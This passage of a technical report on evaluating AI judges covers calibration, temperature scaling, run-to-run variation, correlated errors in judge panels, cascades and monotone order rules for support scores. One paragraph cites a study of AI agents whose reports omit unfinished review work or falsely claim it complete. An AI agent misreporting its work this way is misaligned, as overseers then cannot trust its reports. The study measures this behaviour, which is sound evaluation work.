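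A judge's confidence scores may be well calibrated without helping to identify which verdicts are wrong. If a judge is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong verdicts have the same confidence. A second measure, which Liu and colleagues call conf-AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

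Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 verdicts with 65% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The conf-AUROC is only 0.64, because 9 of the 23 errors are in the high-confidence group.

Liu and colleagues measured both properties in their tests of five decision models and gpt-6-sol. All six were overconfident on average across the five kinds of hallucination, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for jev, pplx, clef and d1, 16 points for gpt-6-sol and 18 for gpt-6-luna. The decision models' average conf-AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, so their confidence helped identify errors but was far from reliable.

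High confidence was least informative in the two GPT-6 models. Gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and these included 69% of its errors. Clef reported that much confidence in only 25% of its verdicts, which included 10% of its errors. The comparison isn't quite fair to gpt-6-sol, which had to write out an estimate of its confidence, while decision models return probabilities directly.

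The decision models were overconfident by an average of 7 points when checking whether a source supported a response. Wrong labels could produce a gap of that size. If 6.7% of labels are wrong, as in Seo and colleagues' sample, a perfect judge that is always certain will appear overconfident by 6.7 points. But wrong labels can't plausibly explain gpt-6-luna's 31-point gap on this task, where its accuracy was below 50% at every confidence level between 55% and 95%.

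A judge's probability can separate supported claims from unsupported ones better than it separates the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested jev on 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Supported claims received a higher probability of support than unsupported ones about 87% of the time, but right verdicts had higher confidence than wrong ones only 72% of the time. Annotators had labelled as supported 29% of the claims to which jev gave about a 5% probability of support, so its "unsupported" verdicts with about 95% confidence were right only 71% of the time.

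Even so, jev's false acceptance rate was 23.2% on all claims but 2.1% on the 35% of claims where it was most confident. A developer who trusted jev only on those claims would need another way to judge the remaining 65%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the conversion. If T is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together and the judge becomes less confident. The developer chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a calibration set.

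Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, fitted T for an entailment model that checks whether a rewritten chat message still means the same as the original. The best value on the validation set of DialFact, a dataset of claims made in conversations, was 4.96, which is a large correction. If a model with three labels gives "entailed" a probability of 99% and splits the rest equally, dividing the logits by 4.96 lowers that probability to about 59%.

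The decision models seem to need smaller corrections. Liu and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's log-odds to the observed log-odds. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. The median slopes for jev, d1 and pplx ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, which would correspond to a T of about 1.8 if the line passed through zero. Clef's was 0.96, so it would need almost no correction of this kind.

Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, so it can't correct a verdict. With two labels, it also keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, which leaves the conf-AUROC unchanged. A value of T fitted on one kind of text may not work on another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while differences between models explained 15%.

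### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Judges that write text usually choose their words partly at random. The setting that controls this randomness is also called temperature, but it is unrelated to temperature scaling. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

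A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, in ten separate runs. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the prompts. On the other 10, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time on average. The same system won overall in all ten runs.

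*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) repeated a judging task that is closer to checking support than choosing the better answer is. Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review and judged whether each report admitted this, left it out or claimed that the review was complete. In eight identical runs, the verdict was the same every time for 91% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a report had left out the unfinished work or claimed completion, a distinction that people might also find hard.

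Do Rosario and Atef report two passes in which jev judged whether the same 495 claims were supported, with balanced accuracies of 72.4% and 73.3%. They couldn't fully document the earlier pass, so its settings may have differed. The 0.9-point change was larger than the 0.6-point gap between jev and gpt-6-astra, the general model they compared it with. On the RAGTruth part of the sample, jev's score rose much more, from 79.0% to 92.7%, mostly because that part had only four unsupported claims and jev wrongly accepted one of them in the earlier pass and none in the later one.

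A developer can reduce random variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. In the tests for *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. But the majority verdict is only the one the judge usually gives, which may be wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts a claim in 90% of runs, the majority verdict will almost always be wrong too.

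Rewording the prompt seems to have little effect on overall accuracy if the question stays the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models label 1,000 premise–hypothesis pairs as entailed, neutral or contradicted. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time with the original prompt, 72.5% with a reworded one and 72.9% with the labels in reverse order. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Individual verdicts could still have changed from prompt to prompt in ways that cancel out in these totals.

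Changing the standard in the prompt has a much larger effect, as Verma's stricter instructions for checking citations showed.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose that three judges are each wrong on 20% of claims, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If they are all wrong on the same claims, the vote's error rate stays at 20%. An intermediate case is that all three are wrong on the same 10% of claims and the rest of their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 13% of claims. Adding more such judges could bring this down towards 10%, but not below it.

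Kohli measured how much the errors of real judges overlap, using nine models from seven companies. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated votes on a different task, predicting the results of website experiments, and finds that 16 votes are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes.

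The vote was slightly more accurate than the best single judge on one of Kohli's datasets (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Weaker judges can outvote the best one, and voting does little to offset this when the judges make the same errors. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

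Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) replaced the most accurate members of a panel with weaker judges that made more distinctive errors, but this raised accuracy by less than one point.

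Some of the overlap in errors may come from the labels. Many of Kohli's pairs divided the human annotators, so a verdict that counted as an error could still be reasonable. A wrong label also makes every judge that is right about the claim appear to be wrong. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, jev and gpt-6-astra were both marked wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. If 6.7% of the labels were wrong and both judges were right on those claims, about 33 of the 66 would be errors in the labels. But Kohli's judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity explains only part of the overlap.

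Votes can still help when judges miss different errors. The system in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) marks invented passages in text that models write about images. Marking the passages that at least two judges flagged worked better than relying on any one judge, on both main measures and in all four languages tested. The vote removed false alarms raised by only one judge and recovered errors that some of the specially trained judges missed.

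### When judges agree and are wrong

Shared errors are especially dangerous when judges have no source to check. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in true claims based on Wikipedia and asked three small models whether the altered claims were true. Their main comparison used only altered claims that GPT-4o had rejected, to leave out changes that were too hard to notice. All three models accepted the same 15.9% of claims with a changed number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For claims with a changed name, all three accepted the same 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate.

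A common rule is to check a claim further only when the judges disagree, which would miss all of these errors. Zhou and Lin instead rechecked every claim the majority had accepted, this time giving the same three models a reference text. False acceptances fell to zero for both kinds of change.

These errors were easy to catch because each one directly contradicted the reference. Zhou and Lin therefore also tested 190 false scientific claims. The number that all three models accepted fell from 10 without a source to none with the abstract of a relevant paper. The models' remaining errors were still correlated, at 0.11. A panel of larger models did worse without a source and unanimously accepted 21 of the 190.

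An entailment judge always has a source, so it should be less prone to this kind of false agreement. But a source can make judges worse at noticing other problems. When false claims contradicted themselves, the majority accepted about 1% of them without a reference and 14% with one.

### Requiring two judges to agree

A developer who wants fewer false rejections can require two judges to agree before rejecting a claim. Suppose each judge has a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate of 20%, with independent errors. Both judges wrongly reject a supported claim only 0.2² = 4% of the time. But an unsupported claim passes unless both judges reject it, so the false acceptance rate rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Youden's J is 1 − 0.04 − 0.36 = 0.6, the same as for one judge.

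Combining two judges can change J if their false acceptance rate, a, differs from their false rejection rate, r. Rejecting a response only when both judges reject it multiplies J by 1 + r − a, which is an improvement if the judges are strict (r > a). Rejecting it when either judge does multiplies J by 1 + a − r, which is an improvement if they are lenient (a > r). Most of the judges in the earlier comparisons were lenient, so the second rule would usually suit them better. Both effects are smaller when the judges share errors.

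Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, evaluated a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, a research prototype that answers questions from clinical guidelines. Ren counted an answer as unfaithful only when two models agreed that it was. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, compared 2,989 answers in each test with the relevant guideline passages, and GPT-5 then re-read only the answers that Lynx had flagged. The second check was necessary because only 36% to 57% of Lynx's flags were correct, depending on the test. Many of the incorrect flags were for omissions or refusals. In the test that used the original prompt and the model Ren chose for the assistant, GPT-5 confirmed 79 flags, so 2.6% of the answers counted as unfaithful.

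Rechecking the answers that Lynx flagged can't find errors in the answers it passed. To estimate how many errors Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 passed answers from each test and applied the result to the rest. The estimated error rate rose from 2.6% to 19%. For a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, this correction raised the rate on one test from 1.0% to 96%, so GPT-5 must have objected to nearly all 50 answers.

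Ren considers the corrected rates unreliable because they mostly reflect long answers, in which GPT-5 objected to sound medical details that were missing from the passages. But under the "according to" test, such details are unsupported even if true, so Lynx may have missed most of the answers with unsupported claims. The low rates are better read as the share of answers with errors that both judges recognized.

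### GauntletScore's readers and RAIM's small judges

Hobbs and Hinson built a partial agreement rule into GauntletScore. Two decision models, Readers A and B, judge each claim. Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model, also judges it unless A and B are both highly confident that the source supports it. GauntletScore starts with even odds of support and adjusts them by a limited amount for each answer. Evidence with a shared origin counts once, and a contradiction counts only when two readers agree on it. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

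The agreement of A and B was a good sign of support. They settled 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims without Reader C, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson also compared GauntletScore with each reader alone:

| System | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 0.57 |
| Reader B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 0.56 |
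| Reader C | 20.5% | 20.3% | 0.59 |
| GauntletScore | 22.5% | 17.5% | 0.60 |

GauntletScore wrongly rejected fewer claims than Reader C and wrongly accepted more, as expected from the arithmetic above for a rule that requires agreement. Its balanced accuracy was 0.4 points higher than Reader C's, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.4, so the combination may be no better than its best reader. It beat Readers A and B by 1.7 and 2.2 points on the full test set.

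If the three readers made independent errors, a simple majority vote with these average rates would have a false acceptance rate of about 20%, a false rejection rate of about 5% and a J of about 0.75. GauntletScore uses a different rule, but the shortfall suggests that its readers share many errors or that many of the labels are wrong.

A panel can learn how much weight to give each judge's output instead of combining the outputs by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 system by Onofri and Di Pietro that learns these weights from labelled examples. It combines ten open-weight judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. On eight benchmarks, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price. A single decision model can offer a similar saving, as pplx did on RAGTruth.

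RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel will beat its best member. Kohli's results suggest this is worth checking. Better weights may not help much when judges make the same errors, since the stable weighting methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

### Asking a second judge about doubtful claims

A cascade keeps the first judge's verdict when that judge is confident and sends the other claims to a second judge. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues used pplx as the first judge and sent jev the 20% of responses on which pplx was least confident. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%. The cascade cost 1.3% as much as gpt-6-sol, which scored 82.7%. A majority vote of pplx, jev and d1 did worse than pplx alone.

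Liu and colleagues chose the 20% share using the same responses they tested it on, which can exaggerate the gain. When they chose the share on four-fifths of the responses and tested it on the rest, the cascade scored 84.2%. That was still clearly better than pplx, but the lead over gpt-6-sol could have been due to chance. They had also picked the models and their order using all the data. On tests of internal contradictions, the best cascade never consulted a second model.

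Do Rosario and Atef's cascade passed jev's less confident claims, about a third of the total, to gpt-6-astra:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| gpt-6-astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The differences in balanced accuracy are too small to be meaningful with 495 claims. Passing on the same share of claims at random worked just as well, so jev's confidence added no measurable benefit. The cascade costs about a third as much as gpt-6-astra, but it accepts more unsupported claims because most of its verdicts still come from jev. When Do Rosario and Atef chose the confidence threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, the cascade appeared to reach 75.8%, which would have looked like a real improvement over both models.

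## Order rules for support scores, and how often judges break them

A judge usually scores one claim at a time, but the scores of related claims should be consistent. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 60% to "the factory closed in May" and 40% to "the factory closed", based on the same source. We can tell without reading the source that at least one of these scores is wrong, because a factory that closed in May has closed.

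A rule that fixes the order of two scores in this way is called a monotone constraint. The table lists four. Here score(S, A) is the judge's probability that claim A holds given source S, and "entails" has the strict logical sense described earlier.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker claim | If A entails B, then score(S, B) ≥ score(S, A) | "She died in her nineties" scores at least as high as "She died aged 92" |
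| Conjunction | score(S, A and B) ≤ score(S, A) | "Experts disagree about weather and labor" scores no higher than "Experts disagree about weather" |
| Containment | If passage T contains all of passage S, then score(T, A) ≥ score(S, A) | A whole article supports a claim at least as well as its first paragraph does |
| Chain | If S supports A, and A entails B, then S supports B | A source that supports "She died aged 92" also supports "She lived past 90" |

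The weaker-claim rule follows from basic probability. If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is true, so B must be at least as probable as A. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove the rule for a model's confidence in its answers. The conjunction rule is a special case, because "A and B" entails A.

The other two rules have similar proofs if support means strict logical entailment. Every circumstance that fits a long passage also fits each part of it, so if one part entails a claim, the whole passage does too. If the source entails A and A entails B, then A is true in every circumstance that fits the source, and B is true whenever A is, so the source entails B.

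An average over claims breaks the conjunction rule. The airline summary discussed earlier averages 0.75, but a perfect judge would give one of its claims a score of 0, so under the rule the whole summary must also score 0. The average measures how much of the summary the source supports, not how likely the whole summary is to hold.

The conjunction rule also doesn't work in reverse. If a judge accepts claims that score at least 0.9, two independent claims that each score 0.92 will both pass, but their conjunction scores only about 0.85 and fails.

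Models can break the conjunction rule even on a simple problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested jev on the conjunction fallacy, a human reasoning error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs with the original wording and incorrectly in all 500 runs with an edited wording. The runs repeated two versions of one problem, without a source, so they can't show how often jev breaks the rule. The original problem is well known, and jev may have learned the answer in training.

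### When extra text removes support

The containment rule can fail if support only requires that a claim be very probable. Take the earlier example of the cardinal killed in a shootout in May 1993. If the next sentence said that he died of his wounds in January 1994, the longer text would no longer support the claim that he died in 1993. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new evidence can overturn an old conclusion. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) derives this property from the principle that a conclusion should depend on whether the evidence for it sufficiently outweighs the evidence against it.

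The rule always holds if support means that some part of the source is enough by itself, because that part is still there when more text is added. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *KEEP-BENCH* to test whether shortened documents kept the necessary evidence. They told their judge, GPT-5.2, to accept a statement that follows from "at least one coherent part" of the text, even if other parts contradict it.

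This definition suits a test of whether a shortened text kept a piece of information. It is riskier for checking answers, because an article that reports a rumour and then refutes it would count as supporting the rumour.

Man and colleagues handled qualifiers separately. One of their invented documents gives the number of wildlife species in a region according to a particular survey, with a warning that other surveys found different numbers. The judge first had to check that the shortened text kept the condition, here the name of the survey, and reject the statement if it didn't. This makes the qualifier part of the claim, so the containment rule still holds. The judge agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 sampled decisions in this part of the benchmark, and on 93% of 300 decisions overall.

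*EdgeJury* (2026) describes a system with the opposite rule. It checks each claim in an answer against answers from several other models and labels the claim "contradicted" if even one of them contradicts it, no matter how many support it. Adding evidence can therefore turn an accepted claim into a rejected one.

This report's definition of support assumes a careful reader who considers the whole source, so the containment rule applies only if the added text doesn't contradict or qualify the evidence. In Godbole and Jia's chunking test, a few claims passed on a chunk but failed on the whole source. Some of these changes may be errors, but others may be correct, because the rest of the source may have qualified the evidence in the chunk.

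A system that keeps the highest score over all chunks always satisfies the containment rule, since an extra chunk can't lower the maximum. It can still be wrong, because it misses evidence that is split between chunks and corrections that are in a different chunk from the error.

Chains fail in a similar way when their steps are only probable. An article about a penguin supports the claim that the animal is a bird, and most birds can fly, but the article doesn't support the claim that this bird can fly. Even without such exceptions, support weakens along the chain. If each of four steps independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 66%.

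### Which edits make a claim weaker

Removing a detail often weakens a claim, but it often strengthens a negated one. "A severe reaction occurred" entails "a reaction occurred", so dropping "severe" gives a weaker claim. "No severe reaction occurred" doesn't entail "no reaction occurred", because there may have been a mild one. Dropping "severe" here gives a stronger claim, which should score no higher than the original.

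*Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) describes contexts, which are sentences with a gap for a word or phrase. A context is upward monotone if putting a more general term in the gap gives a weaker claim, and downward monotone if a more specific term does. The word "every" creates one context of each kind. "Every patient recovered fully" entails "every patient recovered", because "recovered" is more general than "recovered fully". It also entails "every elderly patient recovered fully", because "elderly patient" is more specific than "patient".

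Early inference models often ignored negation. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) made 2,678 sentence pairs by replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers. BERT, a language model trained here on the image captions described earlier, was right on 94.4% of pairs without "not" but on only 2.2% of pairs with it. Guessing would have given 50%, so BERT was answering as if "not" weren't there.

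The cause was probably a lack of suitable examples. Only 38 of the caption pairs had a negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such pairs hardly helped, perhaps because few of them tested this pattern. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT further on their own negated pairs, its accuracy rose to 90.0% on pairs whose substituted words were not in that training set.

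Newer models handle negation much better. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest models mostly handled it well, although versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns when given no worked examples. These tests involved reasoning from general statements with exceptions, not checking a response against a source.

Many constructions besides negation reverse the order. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) lists conditionals and superlatives among them, and notes that linguists still disagree about how to classify "only" and "many". Some edits sound cautious but don't weaken the claim, such as changing "completed" to "planned", an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026). Someone can complete a task without having planned it, so the new claim doesn't follow from the old one. A program that creates test pairs by deleting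 or softening words will therefore put some pairs in the wrong order.

### Checking a response before it is finished

Language models write a response from left to right, so a judge could check it before it is complete. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) define a source as supporting an unfinished text, or prefix, if the source would support some sensible completion of it.

Under this definition, if a prefix is unsupported, so is every extension of it. Any completion of an extension is also a completion of the original prefix, so if the extension had a supported completion, the original prefix would too.

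A support score can rise correctly as text is added if the judge treats each prefix as a finished claim. Suppose a source reports that a drug prevented migraine in mice. "The drug prevents migraine" is unsupported, but adding "in mice" makes it supported, so an ordinary judge's score should rise. Once the text consists of whole sentences, the conjunction rule usually applies, because each new sentence adds another claim. The exception is a later sentence that corrects an earlier one.

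Harary and colleagues built most of their test set from RAGTruth summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. They labelled a prefix as supported if it ended before the first marked passage in its sentence, and as unsupported if it included that whole passage. They left out prefixes that ended partway through the passage. These labels are stricter than the definition, because an unusual continuation such as "according to a rumour that proved false" could turn many of the prefixes labelled unsupported into supported sentences.

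Judges trained on whole sentences did badly on this test. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck had an F1 score of 33.3% for unsupported prefixes. A one-billion-parameter model scored 27.5% after ordinary entailment training and 47.6% after further training on prefixes. The extra training helped most when less than a third of the sentence was available, raising F1 from 4.9% to 27.0%.

Even so, missing context was rarely the main reason for the trained model's mistakes. In a manual review, it explained only one of 30 false acceptances and four of 30 false rejections. A third of the false acceptances came from superficial similarity to the source, a bias that also affects judges of finished claims.

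Once a prefix of a response is labeled unsupported, every longer prefix must be too. A model that scores each prefix separately can break this rule, because nothing in its training guarantees that its scores will never rise as the prefix grows.

### ForceBench: slightly overstated claims

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested whether judges notice when a claim goes slightly further than its source. Their benchmark, ForceBench, pairs a careful claim with an overstated one and keeps the source fixed. It covers five kinds of overstatement, with 39 or 40 pairs of each:

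| Kind | Careful claim | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk to the child | Taking it results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial compared two drugs for prolonged seizures in children | A trial compared them in patients generally |
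| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It currently has nine |
| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically around 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

Each pair had to have a careful claim that the source supported and an overstated one that it didn't. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, using only the cited passage and ignoring whether the claims were true. They agreed fairly well on which to accept (Cohen's kappa 0.78). After they resolved their disagreements and made further checks, 283 pairs remained, of which 198 went into the main test.

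Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash judged the two claims in each pair through separate requests. Four judges and 198 pairs gave 792 comparisons for each prompt. A comparison counted as a violation if the overstated claim scored at least as high as the careful one. The margin is the careful claim's score minus the overstated claim's.

| Prompt | Possible scores | Violations | Average margin |
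|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | 0, 0.5, 1 | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Does the claim go further than the passage warrants? (five kinds listed) | 0, 1 | 24.5% | 0.754 |
| The same question, without the list | 0, 1 | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Irrelevant rubric, such as writing clarity and source authority | 0, 1 | 50.9% | 0.480 |

Asking the judges about strength roughly halved their violations of the order rules. Listing the five kinds of overstatement made no difference, so the judges weren't simply using the list as a guide to the test. With the generic prompt, they did best on relations, where the wording often changes visibly from "associated with" to "causes", and worse on numbers, dates and certainty.

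### What the ties hide

Wang and colleagues counted ties as violations because a tie gives a developer no reason to prefer the careful claim. They also counted unusable replies as violations with a margin of zero. These choices greatly affect the results.

With the strength prompt and its list, the judges put 598 of the 792 pairs in the right order. A correctly ordered pair has a margin of 1, a tie 0 and a reversed pair −1. The average margin was 0.754, so the margins add up to 597 and only one pair was reversed. The other 193 violations were ties or unusable replies. The same calculation for the irrelevant rubric gives about nine reversals out of 403 violations.

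Because the weaker-claim rule allows ties, the judges with the strength prompt followed it almost perfectly. Nearly all their violations were ordinary errors of support. A judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts both claims and a false rejection when it rejects both, and the violation rate doesn't distinguish between these errors.

When the only scores are 0 and 1, the average margin is the share of careful claims accepted minus the share of overstated claims accepted. This is Youden's J if we treat unusable replies as ties. A J of 0.754 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 88%, which sounds much better than a violation rate of 24.5%, although both figures describe the same verdicts. The irrelevant rubric gives a balanced accuracy of 74%.

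The generic prompt is harder to compare with the others because it had a middle label, "partially supported", worth 0.5. This label gave the judges an extra way to avoid ties, yet they had more violations with this prompt, so the change of labels probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the new labels do exaggerate the rise in the average margin. If every correctly ordered pair had counted as 1 and there were no reversals, the generic prompt's margin would have been 0.53 instead of 0.333.

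The irrelevant rubric is a better comparison in one respect, because it used the same labels as the strength prompts. But it may have made the judges worse by distracting them. Some of the violations under the generic prompt may also reflect a looser standard of support rather than carelessness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in the generic and strength prompts differ.

Counting ties as violations also favours methods with finely graded scores. A checker that gave every claim the same score would have a violation rate of 100%, while random scores that never tied would give 50%. Word overlap had a rate of 32.8%, lower than the judges' rates with the generic prompt, but its average margin was only 0.066. It may have done well because the careful claims kept qualifiers such as "may" from the source. A hand-written program that looked for missing qualifiers had a rate of 23.2%,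 slightly better than any of the prompts, but its rules matched the five kinds of overstatement in the test. It still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about time.

### Finding errors without support labels

A developer can use the order rules to find errors without knowing which claims the source supports. If a judge accepts "the factory closed in May" but rejects "the factory closed", at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. If 10% of the pairs tested break the rule and no claim appears in two pairs, at least 5% of the verdicts are wrong. The test doesn't show which verdict in a pair is wrong, and it misses any error that doesn't break a rule.

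ForceBench doesn't have this advantage, because its strict order depends on people having checked that the source supports only the careful claim. Some of its pairs also have no logical order without the source. For example, the claim that New Jersey currently has nine casinos doesn't entail that it had nine in 2019.

Similar tests exist for judges that choose the better of two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two measures that need no human labels. One is how often a judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places. The other is the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to make the judge's choices fit a single ranking.

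Few violations can also mean that the scores contain little information. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model on questions with two steps, such as "Where was the author of *Dracula* born?" The model should be at least as confident about the easier question "Where was Bram Stoker born?" When they measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model broke this rule on 31.0% of questions. Some violations may be due to chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate. When the model rated its own answers, it broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but nearly all of those ratings were close to 0 or 1, and two scores near 1 leave little room for a violation. On a separate set of questions, the ratings also had a much higher calibration error, at least 0.70 compared with 0.25 for the sampled answers.

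Entailment judges could pass order tests for the same reason, since many also return scores close to 0 or 1. A judge that accepts or rejects every claim obeys all four rules. A judge that ignores the source and reports how likely each claim is to be true in the world also obeys them, because those scores are consistent probabilities and extra text never changes them. Pairing claims with unrelated sources, as suggested earlier, would expose such a judge.

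## Making scores obey the order rules

When a judge's scores for related claims break an order rule, a developer can change some of them to make them consistent. The developer can use logic to infer some verdicts from confirmed ones, average scores to remove conflicts, or use a solver to look for the consistent set of verdicts closest to the judge's own. A developer can also train the judge to break the rules less often. All of these methods assume that the rule holds for the texts being judged. The containment rule, for example, fails when later text corrects earlier text.

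### Letting one verdict settle others

*Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (Liu and Ding, 2026) studies systems that search a document for evidence. The candidates are pieces of text, some inside others. For the question "Where was the treaty signed?", they might be the whole document, a paragraph, a sentence in that paragraph and the phrase "the palace". The system predicts how likely each candidate is to contain complete evidence, and a verifier then answers yes or no.

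Each answer can also determine the verdicts on other candidates. If a sentence contains complete evidence, so do the paragraph and the document around it. If a paragraph doesn't, neither does any sentence or phrase inside it. The system uses hard deduction, which means it treats the deduced verdicts as certain and never checks them.

Deduction also changes which candidate is worth checking next. Suppose 10 candidates remain and the goal is to find the smallest one with complete evidence. A long section has a 90% chance of containing the evidence and includes 8 of the other candidates. A "yes" leaves those 8 to search and a "no" leaves only 1, so on average 7.3 remain. A paragraph has a 50% chance of containing the evidence and includes 4 of the others. Checking it leaves 4 or 5, an average of 4.5, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to contain the evidence.

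Liu and Ding compared this rule with always checking the most probable candidate. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims and abstracts, the median number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient passage fell from 6 to 4. On ERASER Evidence Inference, which uses reports of clinical trials, it fell from 16 to 11.

### Averaging scores that are out of order

Hard deduction needs verdicts that the developer is willing to treat as certain. Isotonic projection needs only scores. Let s₁, …, sₙ be a judge's scores for one claim against n nested texts, from the smallest text to the largest. The projection finds new scores f₁, …, fₙ that

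minimize (f₁ − s₁)² + … + (fₙ − sₙ)², subject to f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ

For a chain like this, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact answer. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses it to fit a model's scores to a ranking made by people. The steps are:

1. Treat each score as a group of its own.
2. Find two neighbouring groups in the wrong order, so that the earlier one has the higher average.
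3. Merge them and give every member the average of the merged group.
4. Repeat until no neighbouring groups are in the wrong order.

Suppose a judge gives a claim 0.70 based on a sentence, 0.55 based on the paragraph around it and 0.80 based on the whole document. The sentence scores higher than its paragraph, which breaks the containment rule. The algorithm replaces both scores with their average, 0.625. The document's 0.80 is already higher, so the final scores are 0.625, 0.625 and 0.80.

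A merge can create a new conflict with an earlier group. With scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40, merging the last two gives 0.55, which is below 0.60, so all three are merged into a score of about 0.57.

If some scores are more reliable than others, the developer can give them more weight. In the first example, giving the sentence's score twice the weight of the paragraph's would move both scores to 0.65 instead of 0.625.

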